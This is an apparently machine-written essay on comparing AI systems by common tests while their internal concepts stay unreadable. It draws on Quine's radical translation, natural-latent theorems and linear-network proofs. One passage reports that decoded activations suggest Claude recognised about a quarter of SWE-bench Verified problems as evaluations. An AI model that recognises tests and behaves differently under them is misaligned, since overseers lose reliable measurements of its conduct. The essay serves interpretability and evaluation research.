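# Comparing AI systems' behaviour on common tests without a shared reading of their internal concepts

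## The question and the terms it needs

People mostly compare AI systems by giving them the same test. A common test is a set of questions or situations, called items, that an examiner puts in the same form to two or more systems. Running one takes no knowledge of how the systems work inside, which is useful because that knowledge is limited for modern systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. How much a common test can establish while that gap remains is a question about evidence, and philosophers, test theorists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on parts of it.

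An image classifier is a program that receives a photograph as an array of numbers and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "car". The label with the highest probability is its answer. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 are image classifiers, both neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Suppose that they give the same label to every one of a thousand new photographs. Each network computes layers of intermediate numbers between the photograph and the label. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, took 2,048 numbers per photograph from the last layer before the label in ResNet-50 and 1,280 from that layer in MobileNetV2. Matching labels do not show which numbers in one network, if any, correspond to numbers in the other. Some pattern among ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers may stand for pointed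 ears, but the labels do not show whether MobileNetV2 has a pattern for pointed ears too or identifies cats by another feature, such as fur.

It is tempting to conclude that the two classifiers work alike, and the phrase hides three different claims:

- they behave alike on this test;
- they will behave alike elsewhere;
- they have the same concepts.

Counting labels establishes whether the systems behaved alike on the test, but predicting that they will continue to do so is risky. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, that close agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify the differences. Similar outputs also do not establish that the systems share the same internal concepts.

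Two networks can score almost the same on a test and still arrange their internal representations differently. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained the same kind of classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its last layer had only two numbers, so each photograph became a point on a plane, and photographs with the same label formed clusters. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. Yet the two networks had almost the same test loss (the average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability), 1.19 and 1.18. Their answers to individual photographs did differ, so the experiment does not show that networks with identical answers can differ internally. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational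 Similarity* (2026) gives conditions under which networks with equal output probabilities must have the same last layer, up to an invertible linear change of its axes, but Nielsen and colleagues prove that networks with nearly equal probabilities can still have very different last layers.

### Representations, latent variables and readings

An internal representation is the pattern of numbers that an input produces inside a system. It is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one axis per number. Researchers also call these numbers activations, and they call the unit that produces each one a neuron. If an examiner feeds N photographs to a network and records a layer of D neurons, the result is a table with one row for each of the N photographs and one column for each of the D neurons. When two networks are given the same photographs, the rows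 of their tables match, but the columns don't and may differ in number.

A latent variable is a quantity in a system's model of the world that the system does not observe but that explains what it does observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die of unknown bias. Only the rolls are observed, but once the bias is known, one roll carries no further information about the next. Temperature plays the same role for separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, similarly treats a person's ability as a hidden quantity that explains their right and wrong answers.

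Representations and latent variables are easy to confuse. A representation can be measured directly, since anyone with access to the network can print out all 2,048 numbers. A latent variable is part of a model of the world, and people may disagree about whether a given network has one and where it is among the network's numbers. Matching predictions also don't guarantee matching latent variables. One forecaster might model a loaded die with a single number for its bias, and another with the weight and position of a piece of lead inside it. Their forecasts could still match for every sequence of rolls.

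A reading is a claim about what part of a system's internal representation refers to, such as that a pattern stands for cats or a direction tracks temperature. Reading a concept off a latent variable makes the same sort of claim about a quantity in the system's model. It is harder than it looks to determine what a representation refers to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) connects such claims to the old philosophical problem of what makes a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a case from neuroscience, in which certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture. If representing something requires only a reliable correlation with it, the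 cell represents all three at once.

So a lot depends on how much evidence a reading needs. Baker and colleagues distinguish three standards in use across the sciences. Under the loosest, a pattern represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter one requires that the information bear on the system's goals or come in a form that later stages could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. Without that last requirement, a rat's brain state could count as representing the texture of a maze wall even if the texture made no difference to where the rat went. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires information and use, and also that error be possible, so a pattern that represents cats must be able to occur by mistake, for instance at the sight of a fox. Evidence that a pattern meets one of these requirements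 is not evidence that it meets the others. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, recovering a direction inside a network does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

Current methods for producing readings also call for care. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking activations down into candidate concepts, can yield very different sets of concepts from the same data when only the random starting point changes, so even a single network can have two different sets of readings. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) starts from this problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents another approach, developed for the company's own Claude models. One copy of the model turns an activation into an English description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards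 the pair for an accurate rebuild. The descriptions are easy to follow but sometimes false. One description attributed to the text a phrase about a white jacket that the text did not contain. Checking the text exposes that kind of error, but a wrong description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

### Functional and representational similarity

Functional similarity is how alike two systems' outputs are on the same inputs. The crudest way to measure it is to compare total scores, which can hide differences in the systems' errors. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two systems with almost equal accuracy, one of which classifies bears as cats while the other classifies them as books. Comparing answers item by item is better because it shows how often the systems disagree. Two classifiers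 that each get 10 of 100 photographs wrong have the same total score, but they may disagree on none of the photographs or on as many as 20.

Labels still leave out how confident each system was. To compare whole sets of probabilities, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are two probability distributions over the same options, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log( P(k) / Q(k) ),

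where the sum runs over the options k. The result is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows as Q becomes a worse forecast of outcomes that follow P. Let one classifier give a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and let the other give 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms,

D(P‖Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23
D(Q‖P) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Both classifiers answered "cat", so a count of labels would have shown perfect agreement. For the two CIFAR-10 networks with the shifting truck cluster, Nielsen and colleagues found an average divergence of 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. These values are large compared with those in the cat-and-dog example, and the networks' nearly equal losses did not reveal the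 difference.

Representational similarity is how alike two systems' internal representations are on the same inputs. Many measures of it build on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths: multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Now imagine a network with just two neurons that turns a photograph of a cat into (1, 0) and one of a dog into (0.6, 0.8). A second network does exactly the same computation with its neurons in the opposite order, so that it produces (0, 1) for the cat and (0.8, 0.6) for the dog. All four vectors have length 1, which makes the division unnecessary:

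cat in the first network with cat in the second: 1 · 0 + 0 · 1 = 0
cat with dog, inside either network: 0.6

The two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, but when compared directly they seem to have nothing in common on the cat and to agree almost perfectly on the dog (0.6 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.96). They are identical when compared by how each arranges the same two photographs. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 can't be compared directly at all, because ResNet-50's list has 2,048 numbers and MobileNetV2's has 1,280, so they can't be multiplied entry by entry.

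Ponde and colleagues compared these two networks indirectly, using KL divergence instead of the cosine. For each class, they averaged the activations from 100 images and rescaled the average to sum to one, as a probability distribution does. In both networks, cats and dogs were the most similar pair, and cats and cars the least similar. The comparison needed only photographs that a person had sorted into cats, dogs and cars, not an interpretation of any neuron. The matching order is weak evidence that the networks are alike, because three classes give only three distances, which can be ranked in just six ways.

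There is no agreed best measure. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams mentions a review that documented well over 30 methods. Williams distinguishes measures of how well one system's activity predicts another's from measures of whether both organise their information in the same way. Prediction can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, so a high prediction score does not mean that the two systems are organised alike.

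Functional and representational similarity constrain each other only loosely. Klabunde and colleagues note that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But we can't infer from similar outputs whether the representations are similar. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) also finds a one-way relation, although it defines the terms by information rather than raw outputs. It calls two representations functionally similar for a task when each contains all the information about the task that the other does, and representationally similar when each contains all the information about the input that the other does. Representational similarity then guarantees functional similarity for every task that the input determines.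 The converse fails because two networks can keep everything a task needs but discard different details of the rest of the input.

### What two systems can share

An observable is something that both systems, or an outside examiner, can register: an input, an answer, an action, or an outcome. Shared observables make the comparisons above possible, and they come in a few forms. One is an input that is identical for both systems, down to the last pixel or character. Many systems, including people, may still answer differently when given the same input again, so Xu and colleagues count two presentations of one image as two data points.

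The systems can also choose from the same answer options, and the labels on those options matter when comparing outputs. Researchers may shuffle a layer's neurons when they compare representations, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Klabunde and colleagues observe that if researchers allowed the same shuffling of outputs, a network that was certain of "cat" and one that was certain of "car" would count as equivalent. Free-text answers don't come from a fixed list, so somebody has to decide when two sentences give the same answer, and that decision becomes part of the test.

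For systems that act, a log can supply the reference point. It might show that both programs deleted the file, or that one deleted it and the other asked first, but it doesn't record the reasons for these actions.

"The same situation" is a looser term than any of these. It is the examiner's description, and a system's internal representations need not divide the world the same way. When Ponde and colleagues used the average activation pattern for Indian roads as a baseline, photographs of Turkish roads diverged from it more than new photographs of Indian roads did, although a person would call them all roads. Photographs of sleeping and standing cats, which a person could easily tell apart, had nearly the same spread of divergences from a sleeping-cat baseline.

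With language models, the mismatch can affect what a test measures. An examiner would describe each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, as a piece of software to repair. The English descriptions that Anthropic drew from Claude's activations indicated awareness of being evaluated on 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had allowed the use of their data. These descriptions can be wrong in the ways already described, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if they are even roughly right, Claude represented about a quarter of the problems as software to repair in a test. A second model could receive exactly the same problems and show no such pattern.

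Can an examiner compare two systems without a shared reading of what goes on inside them? What do shared observables add to such a comparison, and where does the comparison fail?

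## Translating between systems that agree on what they observe

The American philosopher W. V. Quine studied this problem in people. In a thought experiment he called radical translation, a linguist tries to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned, with no dictionary, interpreter or related language to help. The linguist has to write a translation manual using only what people say and the circumstances in which they say it. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, points out that the speakers had nothing more to go on when they learned the language as children.

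In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and a linguist tentatively translates this as "Rabbit". Waiting for the speaker to say it again would be a poor way to check, because people don't name everything they see. If the language has words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit", and a speaker uses a different one on each of three occasions, the linguist can't tell from those remarks that the speaker would have accepted the word for "animal" every time. So the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many different situations and notes whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. Quine compares this to the advantage that physics, where people can run experiments, has over astronomy, where they mostly watch. An examiner who gives two AI systems the same test items has a similar advantage over one who only reads logs of their past behaviour.

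At first, the linguist has to guess even which words mean "yes" and "no". The linguist can repeat a speaker's own statements back and see which word usually follows, since people tend to agree with what they would have said themselves. If the guess is wrong, the rest of the research will go badly and the linguist will have to start again.

### Stimulus meaning and observation sentences

In Quine's early account, "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. A stimulation is a pattern of activity at the senses, which for sight means the light that reaches the eye over a short period. A sentence's stimulus meaning, for one speaker at one time, is the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree with it, paired with the set that would prompt the speaker to disagree. Two sentences have the same stimulus meaning if both sets match.

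In practice the match is only rough. A fly unknown to the linguist might hover near rabbits. Any local speaker who glimpsed it above moving grass might then agree to "Gavagai?", while the linguist would see no reason to say "Rabbit". The difference could come from what the word means or from what everybody there knows about rabbits. Quine thought that no experiment could separate the two, because both show up only as a readiness to agree or disagree.

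This problem affects some sentences less than others. Speakers who are looking at the same thing nearly always agree about "Red", and almost as often about "Rabbit". They agree less about "Bachelor", because a man's face doesn't show whether he is married, so the answer depends on whom the speaker knows. Quine called the sentences that speakers reliably agree on in this way observation sentences. Both linguists and children start learning a language from them.

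For a while Quine counted a sentence as observational for a community if each member, taken separately, always gave the same verdict under the same stimulation. The philosopher Lars Bergström noticed that this definition admits sentences on which people in the same situation disagree, such as an angler's "I just felt a nibble." Each angler can answer reliably, but two anglers in one boat may give different answers. Quine then added the requirement that members must also agree with one another when they witness the same occasion. Two systems that each report reliably on their own inputs may therefore have no observable in common.

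### Why agreement leaves reference open

If speakers agree to "Gavagai?" exactly when an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?", the linguist has a firm translation of the whole sentence, something like "There's a rabbit". But the word "gavagai" might refer to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts and a current stage, so speakers would give the same answers whichever of these the word meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it.

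The linguist can't settle the matter by asking whether two things are the same gavagai, because asking requires having already translated "the same as". Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the translation is right, "yes" is evidence that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But a rival manual could translate the same phrase as "belongs to the same animal as", and then "yes" is also the right answer if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts.

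Quine had a general recipe for such rivals, which he called proxy functions. Take any rule f that pairs each object with exactly one other object. Let every name of an object x now refer to f(x), and let every predicate "is P" now mean "is the proxy of something that is P". His example is a cat called Tabitha, whose proxy could be the whole universe minus Tabitha. The sentence "Tabitha is asleep" would then work like this:

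ordinary reading: the cat is asleep;
proxy reading: the universe minus the cat is the proxy of something that is asleep.

The two readings are true in exactly the same circumstances. Since the same holds for every other sentence, no pattern of agreement and disagreement could favour one reading over the other. This is a proof, and it doesn't depend on the details of the rabbit example or its jungle setting.

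Quine's "gavagai" example illustrates the indeterminacy of reference. People often take it to illustrate his bolder claim, the indeterminacy of translation, which holds that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers do and still translate whole sentences in conflicting ways. *Pursuit of Truth* rejects that reading because the translation of "Gavagai" as a sentence is secure. Quine has no real example of the bolder claim, since nobody is likely to carry out radical translation successfully twice on the same language, so he uses an artificial case built on unusual geometries. The indeterminacy of reference is therefore much better supported than the indeterminacy of whole sentences.

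Quine still thought that translation could succeed. He considered a manual good if conversation runs smoothly and the speakers' reactions are mostly predictable, and he thought some manuals were better than others. But he wrote that the translator "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers". He described people who share a language as "dissimilar machines similarly programmed", meaning that society trains them to behave alike without controlling how they are wired inside. This description is almost literally true of two neural networks that give matching answers.

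### Is the shared reference point in the senses or in the world?

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, put his radical interpreter in the linguist's position but set a different task, which was to build a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the model for this theory is the kind of theory of truth that the logician Alfred Tarski developed. For "Gavagai", the theory might contain the line that an utterance is true if and only if there is a rabbit near the speaker at the time.

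Quine and Davidson also start from different evidence. Quine favoured agreement and disagreement because they are behaviour that anyone can check. Davidson started from the attitude of holding a sentence true, and preferred to describe the surrounding circumstances "in terms more like those of the sentence being studied", as quoted in *Davidson's Philosophy of Language of the Field Linguist*. The interpreter should therefore record rabbits rather than patterns of light. Since people hold sentences true partly because of what they mean and partly because of what they believe, the interpreter must separate the two. Davidson did this through charity, the assumption that speakers are mostly right about the obvious things around them. Quine's linguist uses a milder form, avoiding translations that turn ordinary remarks into glaring falsehoods.

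The principle of charity does not rule out translating a word as "undetached rabbit parts" rather than "rabbit". A proxy function reinterprets names and predicates together, so a speaker's true sentences remain true. Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, a study of the dispute between Quine and Davidson, reports that Davidson regarded the remaining choice between translations as harmless.

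Quine and Davidson argued for years about where to locate the shared reference point. On a proximal theory it is the stimulation of the senses, and on a distal theory it is the object or event that both people are responding to. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine said the linguist should match stimulations and not animals, because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same "Gavagai" from the speaker and a real one in bad light might not. But the linguist and the speaker have no nerve endings in common, so to say that they received the same stimulation, one would have to assume that their receptors correspond one to one. By 1965 Quine thought this assumption was implausible, and also that it ought not to matter whether it was true.

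Davidson proposed to move the stimulus outwards to the nearest cause that both people share, which would usually be the rabbit. In an imaginary case, a passing warthog produces in a speaker the same pattern of stimulation that a rabbit produces in the linguist. If the linguist matches stimulations, they will translate the speaker's word for the animal as "rabbit", and the speaker will be wrong every time. Matching causes gives "warthog" instead, which makes the speaker usually right. Davidson argued that the proximal theory permits correct translations on which people are wrong about nearly everything, and that anybody who accepts this must wonder whether they are wrong in the same way. Greimann (2005), in *Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning*, finds the argument unsound but still rejects the proximal theory, because it would make the truth of "Snow is white" depend on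 the properties of the speaker instead of those of snow.

Quine moved closer to Davidson's view but kept locating stimulation at the nerve endings, because he wanted to know how evidence gets from the senses into science and found "shared situations" too vague to replace it. He dropped the requirement that stimulations match from one person to another. Instead, the linguist imagines being in the speaker's position and asks what one would say from there. Quine later explained that this works so well because natural selection has given people similar standards of what resembles what, so observers can agree about the object even though their stimulations differ. Vilardo argues that Davidson's criticism was a main reason for these changes, and that Quine still treated the link between speaker and object as merely causal, while Davidson thought it gave words their content. In practice, the two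 ended up nearly agreeing on where a translator should look for common ground.

An examiner comparing AI systems can use either kind of reference point. Two image classifiers can receive exactly the same array of numbers, so their proximal match is perfect, which is never true of two people. But if a toy rabbit and a live one would produce the same pixels, agreement on those pixels still doesn't show that either classifier keeps track of rabbits. Two robots with different cameras, like the linguist and the speaker, have no input in common, so an examiner has to compare them through the object in front of both.

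### When one agent's latent variable fixes another's

Proxy functions work because nothing restricts how a speaker's terms relate to what the speaker observes. Wentworth and Lorell start from the same indeterminacy and add restrictions. They note that translation clearly works in practice, since children learn words from a few examples and trained networks seem to develop similar representations. Their theorem gives conditions under which translation must work.

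Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include two observables, X1 and X2. Alice's model also has its own latent variable, L, and Bob's has its own, M. Each latent variable may consist of many quantities. Three assumptions connect the models.

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
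- They divide what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way.
- Each agent's latent accounts for everything that links X1 to X2. For Alice this means that P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) · P(X2 | L), and likewise for Bob with M.

The last condition, called mediation, means that once Alice knows the value of L, learning X1 gives her no further information about X2. The agents may disagree about anything else in the world, and their latents may differ to any extent.

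If L is a function of M, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out Alice's. For Alice to be certain of this whatever latent Bob uses, L must also satisfy a condition called redundancy. Each observable on its own must be enough to determine L, so that L = f(X1) = g(X2) for some functions f and g. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

If two copies of the same newspaper are picked up in different cafés, the edition is redundant because either copy is enough to identify it. The edition also mediates between the copies, because someone who knows it can learn nothing more about one copy from the other. The coffee stains on the two copies, for example, are unrelated. The price printed on the front is redundant too, but it does not mediate. Many editions have the same price, so someone who knows only the price can still learn which articles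 are in one copy by reading the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. For latents that take separate values, a little algebra does the same work. Here is why redundancy is enough:

1. Alice can compute L from either observable, so f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal. That is a fact about which combinations of X1 and X2 occur, and Bob gives every combination the same probability as Alice does. So f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal in Bob's model as well.
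2. Fix one value of Bob's latent M. Because M mediates, X1 and X2 are now independent, and therefore so are f(X1) and g(X2).
3. Pick any value that L might take, and let p be the probability that f(X1) has this value, given the fixed M. The probability that g(X2) has it is also p, because the two are always equal. The probability that both have it is p for the same reason. But they are independent, which makes the probability that both have it p · p.
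4. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. Given Bob's latent, one value of L is certain and all others are impossible.

To prove the converse, suppose Alice is guaranteed that L is a function of whichever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X1 itself, which mediates trivially because X2 can't add any information about X1 once X1 is known. L must therefore be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so L must be a function of X2 too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition. Mediation by L must be assumed separately, because a constant is a function of any variable but explains none of the dependence between X1 and X2.

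The guarantee runs in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the first copy of the newspaper, including its stains, Bob can work out the edition but Alice cannot work out the stains. Each latent determines the other only when both are natural, and then they differ only in their labels. A natural latent is thus the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could lead many kinds of mind to settle on the same concepts. A system with little room to store information would benefit from the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with missing inputs would benefit from tracking what every input reveals. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about how systems learn that the proof does not establish.

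This answers Quine only partly. "A rabbit is present" and "an undetached rabbit part is present" are true in exactly the same situations, so treated as variables, they are the same variable. A proxy function pairs objects one to one, so replacing each value of a latent with its proxy loses no information, and the theorem cannot distinguish the original latent from the swapped one. It can guarantee that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but it does not determine what either latent means. It does rule out a worse possibility, in which Bob predicts the observables as well as Alice does but has nothing that corresponds to her concept.

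### Temperature and a biased coin

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Let X1 and X2 be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of gas, in a closed container at equilibrium, and let Alice's latent be the temperature. In an ideal gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and estimating it from N molecules gives a typical relative error of √(2/(3N)). A speck of air less than a twentieth of a millimetre across contains about a trillion molecules. The error is then under one part in a million, or roughly 0.0002 degrees at room temperature. Two such specks would nearly always give the same temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree, so redundancy very nearly holds. Mediation very nearly holds too, because the chaotic motion of the molecules erases any other information one chunk might carry about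 a distant one.

Bob might come from a scientific tradition without thermometers and describe the gas by the average speed of its molecules, by its pressure (if the volume and the number of molecules are fixed), or by a complete list of what every molecule in the first chunk is doing. As long as his description accounts for everything the two chunks have in common, Alice's temperature follows from it.

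Real cases are almost never exact. If the temperature is very close to 20.05 degrees, one chunk may round to 20.0 and the other to 20.1. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure how badly each condition fails. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains, on average, after seeing only one of the observables. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. If Bob's latent mediates with error e₁ and Alice's is redundant with error e₂, then

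uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ e₁ + 2 · e₂.

The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. One agent's latent is the bias, while the other's records only whether the first batch contained more heads or more tails (the median of the flips). Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly and e₁ = 0.

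The redundancy error is harder to calculate. The first batch determines its own majority, but the second batch only allows a guess at it. If the second batch has 600 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too, so there is practically no uncertainty. If the second batch has 520 heads, the chance of a majority of heads in the first is only about 81%, which leaves 0.7 bits of uncertainty. At 500 heads, the uncertainty is a full bit. All counts from 0 to 1,000 are equally likely, and the average uncertainty over them is 0.058 bits. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty in those cases is up to one bit.

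With e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The bound counts the redundancy error twice, once for each batch, although the first batch has none. Counting each batch's error separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, compared with a full bit for someone who has no information, so the guarantee is conservative but still informative.

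The example also shows why the guarantee is one-way. Knowing the bias nearly determines the majority, but knowing that heads were in the majority only narrows the bias to between about one half and one. The majority is redundant but not a mediator, so it is not a natural latent.

### What the guarantee depends on

Step 1 of the proof requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. The theorem is robust to small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always to small differences in prediction. For example, Alice believes that two screens are usually blank but show the same random string of a million binary digits once in a thousand trials, while Bob believes they are always blank. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. Alice's latent is whatever the screens are showing, and it is perfectly natural. Bob needs no latent, because nothing varies in his model. Calculated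 with Alice's probabilities, Bob's model leaves about 1,000 bits of her latent undetermined (one thousandth of a million). Doubling the length of the string would double that number, even though their predictions would be no further apart.

Alice and Bob predict different things, so they could settle their difference by experiment. But they would need about a thousand trials, on average, to see the first string, and a common test with 300 items would miss it about three times in four. The loophole closes if both agents start from a universal prior, which gives some weight in advance to every pattern a computer program could generate, but neither people nor trained networks start from one.

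The guarantee also depends on how the agents divide their observations. Suppose that, for the same gas, X1 is the positions of all the molecules and X2 is their velocities. In an ideal gas at equilibrium, the molecules are spread evenly through the container at any temperature, so the temperature can't be inferred from the positions and the redundancy condition fails. Positions and velocities are also independent of each other, so Bob can explain their relationship without a latent. The gas still has a temperature, but Alice is no longer guaranteed that Bob's model contains it.

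Often there is no natural latent. An exact one requires some fact that can be determined with certainty from each observable and that accounts for everything the two have in common. Suppose the observables are whether it rains today in each of two neighbouring towns. Each town has rain on half of all days, and their weather matches on 90% of days. Using the first town's weather as the latent gives perfect mediation but a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, because the first town's weather can't be reliably inferred from the second's. Using a constant gives perfect redundancy but a mediation error of 0.53 bits, because it leaves the whole correlation unexplained. Both errors are about half of the one bit of information in each town's weather. Larger samples can help, just as the coin's bias can be estimated much better from a thousand flips than from one. For this reason Wentworth and Lorell recommend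 grouping many small observations into a few large ones. With 1,000 rolls of a die, two batches of 500 give a much better bound than 1,000 separate observables.

The physics of gases gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim suggested by the name "natural", that the useful divisions exist in the world and any capable mind would find them. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists group its microscopic states into cells, and the classical laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be. The entropy of the exact distribution over microscopic states never rises, and the familiar increase appears only after the grouping. An observer with other instruments or interests might group the states differently and get different large-scale variables. Temperature also doesn't correspond to a single microscopic quantity, since radiation has a temperature but contains no molecules.

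This objection doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only once Alice and Bob have accepted a division. It does count against treating the theorem as evidence that all minds will share concepts, but how strongly depends on the case. Almost any two large, separated chunks of gas yield the same temperature, so observers who draw the boundary in different places will still agree, while those who separate positions from velocities won't. To rely on the theorem, an examiner has to show that both systems respect the chosen division, and agreement on a test score doesn't show that.

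### Observable to whom?

X1 and X2 must also be observable to both agents, and whether something is observable depends on the agent. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) build this into their definitions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An agent's observables are the variables it can directly access when it makes a decision, and all other variables are latent for it. Their historical example is Neptune. Astronomers first inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it was latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position. Neptune therefore passed something like the redundancy test, because the orbit of Uranus and the telescope observation gave nearly the same place in the sky. From then on, astronomers with a good enough telescope could use the planet itself as a shared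 reference point.

Two systems with direct access to the same data can still disagree. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its camera pictures and laser scans to a human operator. The drone and the operator have the same observables, and the true shapes of the surrounding objects are latent for both. But the drone can interpret the laser scans, which arrive as clouds of points, and the operator can't, so the drone's guesses about shape and distance may be much better. The two would also predict the next scan differently, so they don't satisfy the first assumption of the translation theorem.

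Friedl and colleagues assume in their proofs that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. They acknowledge that this sets aside the hard problem of what an honest answer would be when a person asks about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model. Natural latents remove part of that problem. If a person's concept is natural over observables that the AI predicts in the same way, and the AI's own latents account for how those observables are related, then the AI's model must contain the information the person is asking about, though someone would still have to find it. For concepts that are not natural in this sense, which may well include many that people care about, the theorem does not guarantee that the information is there.

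## Proofs that matching behaviour leaves internal representations open

The theorem on natural latents concerns what two agents must share if their predictions match. If two neural networks always give the same outputs, how much can their internal representations still differ?

A two-layer linear network is about the simplest system with an inside. It multiplies an input x by a matrix W1 to get a hidden representation, and multiplies that by a matrix W2 to get the output, W2·W1·x. Now take any invertible matrix Q. Replace W1 by Q·W1 and W2 by W2·Q⁻¹. The new output is

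W2·Q⁻¹·Q·W1·x = W2·W1·x,

which equals the old output for every possible x. Only the hidden representation has changed.

Let W1 and W2 both be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and let Q = diag(10, 1), which multiplies a vector's first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Input | Hidden representation, original | Hidden representation, transformed | Output of both |
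|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the original network, (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the transformed network, its similarity is 0.995 with (1, 0) and 0.10 with (0, 1). Someone who looked only at the hidden layer would conclude that the transformed network treats (1, 1) and (1, 0) as nearly the same. But its second layer undoes the stretching, so the two networks would give the same answers on any common test, however long.

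This is worse than reordering the neurons, because stretching also changes the cosines within a network.

### Which solutions leave the similarities open

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every choice of weights with which a two-layer linear network reaches the lowest possible error on its training data. They distinguish four overlapping classes, measuring size throughout by the sum of squared entries:

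- general linear solutions, which include all weights that reach the lowest error;
- least-squares solutions, which also make the combined map W2·W1 as small as possible;
- minimum representation-norm solutions, which keep the hidden representations of the training inputs and the second layer's weights small;
- minimum weight-norm solutions, which keep the weights of both layers small.

General linear and least-squares solutions allow almost any pattern of similarities between hidden representations. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant, and the network still performed the task as well as any network could. The similarity between two items' representations was then unrelated to the hierarchy.

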